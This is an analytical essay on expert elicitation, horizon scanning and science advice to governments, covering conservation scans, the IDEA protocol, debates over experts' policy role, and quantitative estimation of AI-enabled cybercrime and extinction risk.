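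The annual reviews are weaker evidence because they are selective. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues describe their review as a summary of issues that the 2015 scan correctly identified as growing. They say that electric cars far exceeded a projection of 2% of the world's passenger cars by 2020, but they cite a 5% share of sales that year. New cars are a small part of all the cars on the road, so the two percentages are not comparable. The review in the 2026 scan covers six issues from 2016, including artificial superintelligence. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but the review's examples, such as software that identifies species, fall far short of superintelligence.

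Even an impartial reviewer would struggle to decide what counts as success. The 2016 list included unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreats. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans such fishing for at least 16 years, so the threat has not materialised. The listing may have been a false alarm or a warning that governments heeded, and Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether listing an issue changed what happened to it. There is some evidence that the 2012 scan had influence. Sutherland and colleagues report, citing a personal communication, that American food safety regulators learned partly from that scan about the ecological effects of sterile farming, in which growers keep wildlife away from crops.

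A group can also name the right threat and miss its most important consequences. In 2020, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, the South African team listed the spread of diseases from animals to people. They expected the issue to encourage conservation by drawing attention to the links between human and animal health. They did not foresee that lockdowns would stop the tourism that pays for much conservation work. South Africa's tourism sector lost more than 40% of its jobs. Seymour and colleagues reply that scans are meant to prepare people for possible futures, not to predict perfectly. That is a reasonable defence, but a conservation manager who had prepared for the issue as the team described it would not have been ready for the loss of income.

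Narrower questions produce clearer results. Hulme describes an exercise that ranked the invasive species most likely to threaten Britain. The quagga mussel came top and turned up there five months after publication. A similar European exercise identified the red fire ant as a high risk, but the ant had already settled in Sicily when the results appeared. Hulme prefers to call these exercises environmental scanning, because they look for known species in the near future. He recommends that horizon scanners also state when they expect each issue to emerge, which would help officials decide how urgently to act and allow reviewers to check the list.

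### Who takes part

Hulme argues that experts tend to notice change in the fields they already know, and that most of the issues found by scans of biological invasions were already familiar to researchers. One such group did not anticipate a global pandemic or the rise of AI. He suggests asking each member to propose at least one highly improbable event. The Cambridge organisers have tried to limit familiar issues by challenging any that more than 55% of members have heard of, but this doesn't help identify events that no member thinks to propose.

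The Cambridge scans have a narrow membership for an exercise with a global subject. The 2014 scan had 20 authors, of whom 13 gave British addresses and none gave an address in Africa or Asia. The 2026 scan had 26, of whom 19 gave British addresses, a slightly larger share. The organisers consult far more people than they invite to take part, about 700 for the 2026 scan, but they could say only that more than 10% of those consulted came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Sutherland and Ockendon acknowledge that finding diverse members is a continuing challenge, and say they have particularly struggled to find people with a broad grasp of new technologies.

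Recruiting through published research would not correct this. In *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, Sigmund, Barra and colleagues (2026) point out that scientists in poorer countries publish less because they have less money, and that people who live with pollution may notice it before researchers do. They cite a South African study of water research that gathered questions from more than 2,000 participants before inviting selected specialists to a workshop.

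A meeting can be unbalanced even when the invitation list is balanced. For the policy scan, Parker and colleagues invited 53 people from the science community, and 31 came. They also invited 30 from consultancies, charities, industry and journalism, and six came. Scientists made up 41% of the people invited and 56% of those who voted. Parker and colleagues published these figures, so readers can allow for the imbalance. Sigmund and colleagues found no such details for a recent foresight exercise by the United Nations Environment Programme, which did not disclose how it had chosen individual experts.

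Organisers can influence more than who is invited. In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) analysed eight foresight documents from the World Health Organization and argued that the way the WHO framed the exercises, chose methods and used experts steered the results towards its existing priorities and made its AI policy look more legitimate. Tucker was interpreting published documents, so the analysis cannot show what the experts would have said under a different organiser.

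Seymour and colleagues think the make-up of their group probably influenced which issues it found, and they suggest adding farmers, people from industry and holders of indigenous knowledge next time. Researchers could measure this effect cheaply, at £9,000 a scan, by giving two differently composed groups the same subject in the same year and comparing their lists.

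## Should experts advise, or only supply evidence? Objections and later use

In the University of Cambridge release, Burgman said officials should be clear whether they want an expert to estimate a fact, predict an outcome or recommend a course of action. He thought experts could help with estimates and predictions if someone managed the process properly, but he opposed asking them for recommendations because advice "assumes the expert shares the same values and objectives" as the decision maker.

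### What a decision about a cull involves

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to slaughter all the cattle on 12 infected farms. Vets estimate a 40% chance that the disease will spread across the county if she does nothing, and 10% if she orders the cull. A wider outbreak would cost £10 million, and the cull would cost the 12 farmers £2 million.

Doing nothing has an expected cost of £4 million (40% of £10 million). The cull has an expected cost of £3 million (the farmers' £2 million plus 10% of £10 million), so it is cheaper. But the 12 farmers would certainly lose their herds, to protect neighbours who would more likely than not have escaped anyway. If the minister thinks a loss the government imposes on a few people should count double, the cull costs the equivalent of £5 million and she should not order it.

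The two options are equal if she counts the farmers' losses one and a half times. A vet's training gives no basis for deciding whether the right figure is higher or lower. A vet who tells her to go ahead has picked a figure for her, perhaps without noticing. Hemming and colleagues likewise reserve the IDEA protocol for scientific questions, "not value judgments".

Experts can still do more than supply numbers. In *Scientific advice in a troubled world*, Peter Gluckman, then chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, described "brokers" who interpret research for officials. He wrote that a broker explains the options, the costs and benefits of each and the gaps in knowledge, but does not choose an option. A broker could give the minister useful advice and leave the value judgement to her by saying that the cull is the better option unless she counts the farmers' losses at least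 one and a half times.

Experts disagree about how far to go beyond supplying evidence. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* (2015) identified four outlooks among specialists in one field. "Early warners" wanted precautionary measures, "pro-science experts" preferred to monitor the risks, "status quo experts" saw no need for more regulation, and "issue advocates" thought scientists should engage with policymakers and interest groups. The advice an official received would have depended on which expert they asked. Some of the disagreement may have been about evidence rather than values, and asking for estimates separately from recommendations would help the official tell the difference.

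### The letter to *Nature*

Later that year, three policymaking researchers, Oliver, Wellstead and Cairney (2015), called the comment "naive at best, and antidemocratic at worst" in *Policy advice*, a short letter to *Nature*. They wrote that policymakers also respond to public opinion, inherited policies, institutional rules, money, unexpected events and their trust in particular people. In their view, Sutherland and Burgman had reduced policymaking to a "linear, technocratic process" that turns evidence into policy. They also accused the two of repeating stereotypes about academics and policymakers, and of undermining colleagues who work to get research used.

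Cairney, Oliver and Wellstead had little room for argument in their letter. They made their case more fully the next year in *To Bridge the Divide between Evidence and Policy* (2016), which does not cite the comment. They distinguish uncertainty, a lack of information, from ambiguity, which arises when people can understand the same problem in different ways. A government that sees smoking mainly as an epidemic is more likely to control tobacco than one that sees tobacco mainly as a source of income. A better estimate of deaths from smoking reduces the uncertainty but does not settle which view prevails, and the prevailing view affects which evidence the government asks for.

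The charge that the comment treats policymaking as linear is partly fair. All eight recommendations concern the quality of experts' judgements rather than whether anyone acts on them. That omission matters because Sutherland and Burgman wrote that ignoring their techniques leads to "more frequent, and more serious, policy failures", which is true only if decisions depend heavily on experts' estimates. A minister with no money to compensate farmers, for example, may reject a cull whatever the vets tell her. Gluckman thinks that policymakers in a democracy have a right to ignore the evidence, even when that is unwise.

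However, leaving out politics does not make the methods wrong. A minister who does want to know how far a disease will spread needs a good estimate, and Oliver and colleagues offered no reason to think the recommended methods would give her a worse one.

Oliver and colleagues did not explain why they thought the advice might be antidemocratic. If they meant that experts would take decisions away from elected politicians, they were mistaken, because Sutherland and Burgman wanted to leave value judgements to the decision makers. The objection is stronger if it is about who decides what to ask. In the cull example, someone had already chosen to measure losses in money, count only losses within the county and compare slaughter with doing nothing. A farmer might have asked about vaccination instead. These choices involve values and are made before any expert gives a number. Cairney and colleagues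 add that presenting an issue as technical tends to restrict the discussion to experts.

It can also exclude people with useful knowledge. In *Have We Had Enough of Experts?* (2025), the Cambridge physicist Athene Donald discusses a recent argument that governments should take more account of knowledge that is hard to measure. She mentions earlier research on sheep farmers affected by fallout from the Chernobyl accident. Similarly, cattle farmers may know better than a vet which animals move between which farms.

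The IDEA protocol could include farmers and other residents, since it is open to anyone who understands the question. But Hemming and colleagues recommend diversity to make the estimates more accurate, not to give the people affected a say in what the organisers ask. A government could give them that say by consulting them before it settles the questions.

Cairney and colleagues' suggestions are not obviously more democratic. The strategies they draw from policy research include forming alliances with like-minded people and telling simple stories that "help manipulate people's biases". They argue that if scientists stay out of advocacy, policymakers will rely on stories from vested interests. They also accept that many scientists cannot follow this advice, and suggest milder steps, such as rewarding academics who produce research with policymakers. But a scientist who exploits an official's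 biases to get a policy adopted has less accountable influence than a vet who supplies a range and leaves the decision to the minister.

The complaint about stereotypes is more convincing when applied to policymakers than to academics. Sutherland and Burgman had evidence for doubting experts' views of themselves, including the 2010 workshops. Their remark that policymakers use expert evidence as though it were data is a broad generalisation with exceptions. Baddeley (2017), in *Experts in policy land*, describes a British committee on hazardous substances that includes toxicologists, biochemists and social scientists. The committee developed a system for judging the quality of evidence, from experiments to anecdotes, when data are scarce. The Australian officials who asked Burgman and his colleagues for help are another exception.

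There is no known published reply to the letter by Sutherland or Burgman.

### The proposals for the British civil service

Sutherland and Burgman returned to the subject in January 2020, when the British government's chief scientific adviser was trying to recruit more scientists and engineers as civil servants. Rose, Burgman and Sutherland (2020), in *The civil service doesn't just need more scientists*, argued that new recruits would not be enough without changes to how departments work. They proposed that the civil service should

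- scan routinely for future issues in every department
- consider more options, with help from outside experts, businesses and charities
- store and summarise evidence so that staff can find it
- teach more civil servants to judge the quality of research
- collect independent estimates from a diverse group instead of relying on eminent scientists
- use procedures such as the Delphi method to make decisions, and separate facts from values when discussing trade-offs.

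Rose and colleagues do not mention the letter, but their proposals answer some of the objections and pay much more attention to institutions. They report from their own secondments to government that staff can struggle to find research the civil service itself commissioned, which delays decisions or leads people to gather the same evidence again. They also want departments to employ more skilled "science brokers" to manage dealings with experts, which makes it hard to accuse them of undermining people who bring research into government.

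Rose and colleagues say much less about politics, and their plan has no clear place for public opinion, elections or money. The public would take part mainly through charities and other organisations, and civil servants with scientific training would help run the discussion of trade-offs. Donald, who has chaired science advisory committees for two government departments, lists ministerial direction, electoral acceptance and money among the things that count alongside evidence. Rose and colleagues also write that the changes "wouldn't be hard to introduce", although they report civil servants' complaint that there isn't time to make them, and they put the problem down to inertia. Oliver and colleagues would probably find this naive as well.

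Moore and MacKenzie (2020), in *Policymaking During Crises*, deal more directly with how politicians use experts. They point out that British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science" during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the experts disagreed among themselves and science alone could not settle what to do. Moore and MacKenzie suggest that expert committees publish minority reports or vote openly, or that rival experts question one another before an audience. Open disagreement would make it harder for politicians to present their own judgements as scientific conclusions, and easier for them to change course later without seeming inconsistent.

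Structured elicitation could supply much of this, because each expert gives a separate answer and explains it. If a minister receives only the average, say a 10% chance that the disease will spread after a cull, she can say that she is following the science. If she must also publish the individual answers, which range from 2% to 35%, she will have to explain why she thought the cull was worth the risk. Publishing them need not damage confidence in the experts. Moore and MacKenzie cite a study in which giving people numerical estimates of uncertainty did not appreciably reduce their trust.

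### Who has cited the comment

The letter by Oliver and colleagues, which criticises the comment, is the only confirmed citation of it in work on science advice or risk governance. Other citations very probably exist, so this does not show that researchers ignored the comment, but it leaves little basis for claiming that the comment changed how people think about expert advice.

Similar recommendations in later work are not evidence of influence either. Baddeley recommends diverse committees to protect against groupthink, but she draws on behavioural economics and does not cite the comment. Neither Gluckman nor Moore and MacKenzie cite it. Even the guide to the IDEA protocol, which Burgman helped to write, cites his book on expert judgement but not the comment. Researchers who adopt the protocol may therefore never have seen the advice to governments.

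### Estimating the risks of AI

A recent example comes from SaferAI, which works on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the IDEA protocol and cite the 2018 guide for it, but not the comment. They want to estimate how much harm AI could do by helping criminals, and have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks.

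They divide each type of attack into parts that experts can estimate separately: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, and each successful attack costs $2 million. On average, ten of the 100 attempts succeed, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate of the middle step to 60%, the expected damage rises to $30 million.

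To estimate that kind of change, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably complete tasks up to a certain difficulty in a standard test. They might ask how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The experts go through the IDEA steps for about five levels of ability. Modelling one type of attack can take them up to a month of part-time work.

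Murray and colleagues turn each expert's answers into probability distributions, then run a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws values from that person's distributions. The guide instead recommends averaging the ends of the experts' ranges.

To save time, they also tried replacing the experts with a language model playing five cybersecurity specialists. Its answers closely followed those of one of the two human groups. But five characters played by the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and averaging their answers cannot remove those.

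The result is an estimate such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage over a year. Whether that risk is acceptable remains a value judgement, which a regulator could make by setting a limit. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules as an example, which require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm to check their estimates against, and that their method probably underestimates the total risk where rare events cause most of the damage.

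The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different use of probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable past events or reliable theory from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI.

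Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, and few people changed their minds. Discussion helps most when someone has misread the question or knows a fact that others lack, but neither seems to explain most of this disagreement.

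Testing experts, as Sutherland and Burgman advise, would not solve the problem of experts exaggerating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was which. A good record on everyday questions is therefore almost no evidence that an expert avoids this error.

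The two positions are mostly compatible because they concern different questions. Murray and colleagues ask about financial damage over the next year from familiar kinds of crime, where experts can learn from past attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects if the question is precise enough for people to agree later on the answer. The positions conflict where Murray and colleagues suggest extending their method to loss of control over AI. Dividing such an event into steps helps only if experts have evidence about each step.

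Besides criticising the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that those who want restrictions must justify their estimates, because restrictions limit freedom. That is reasonable, but how much evidence a government needs before limiting freedom to prevent a disaster is a value judgement, and expertise in computer science does not settle it.
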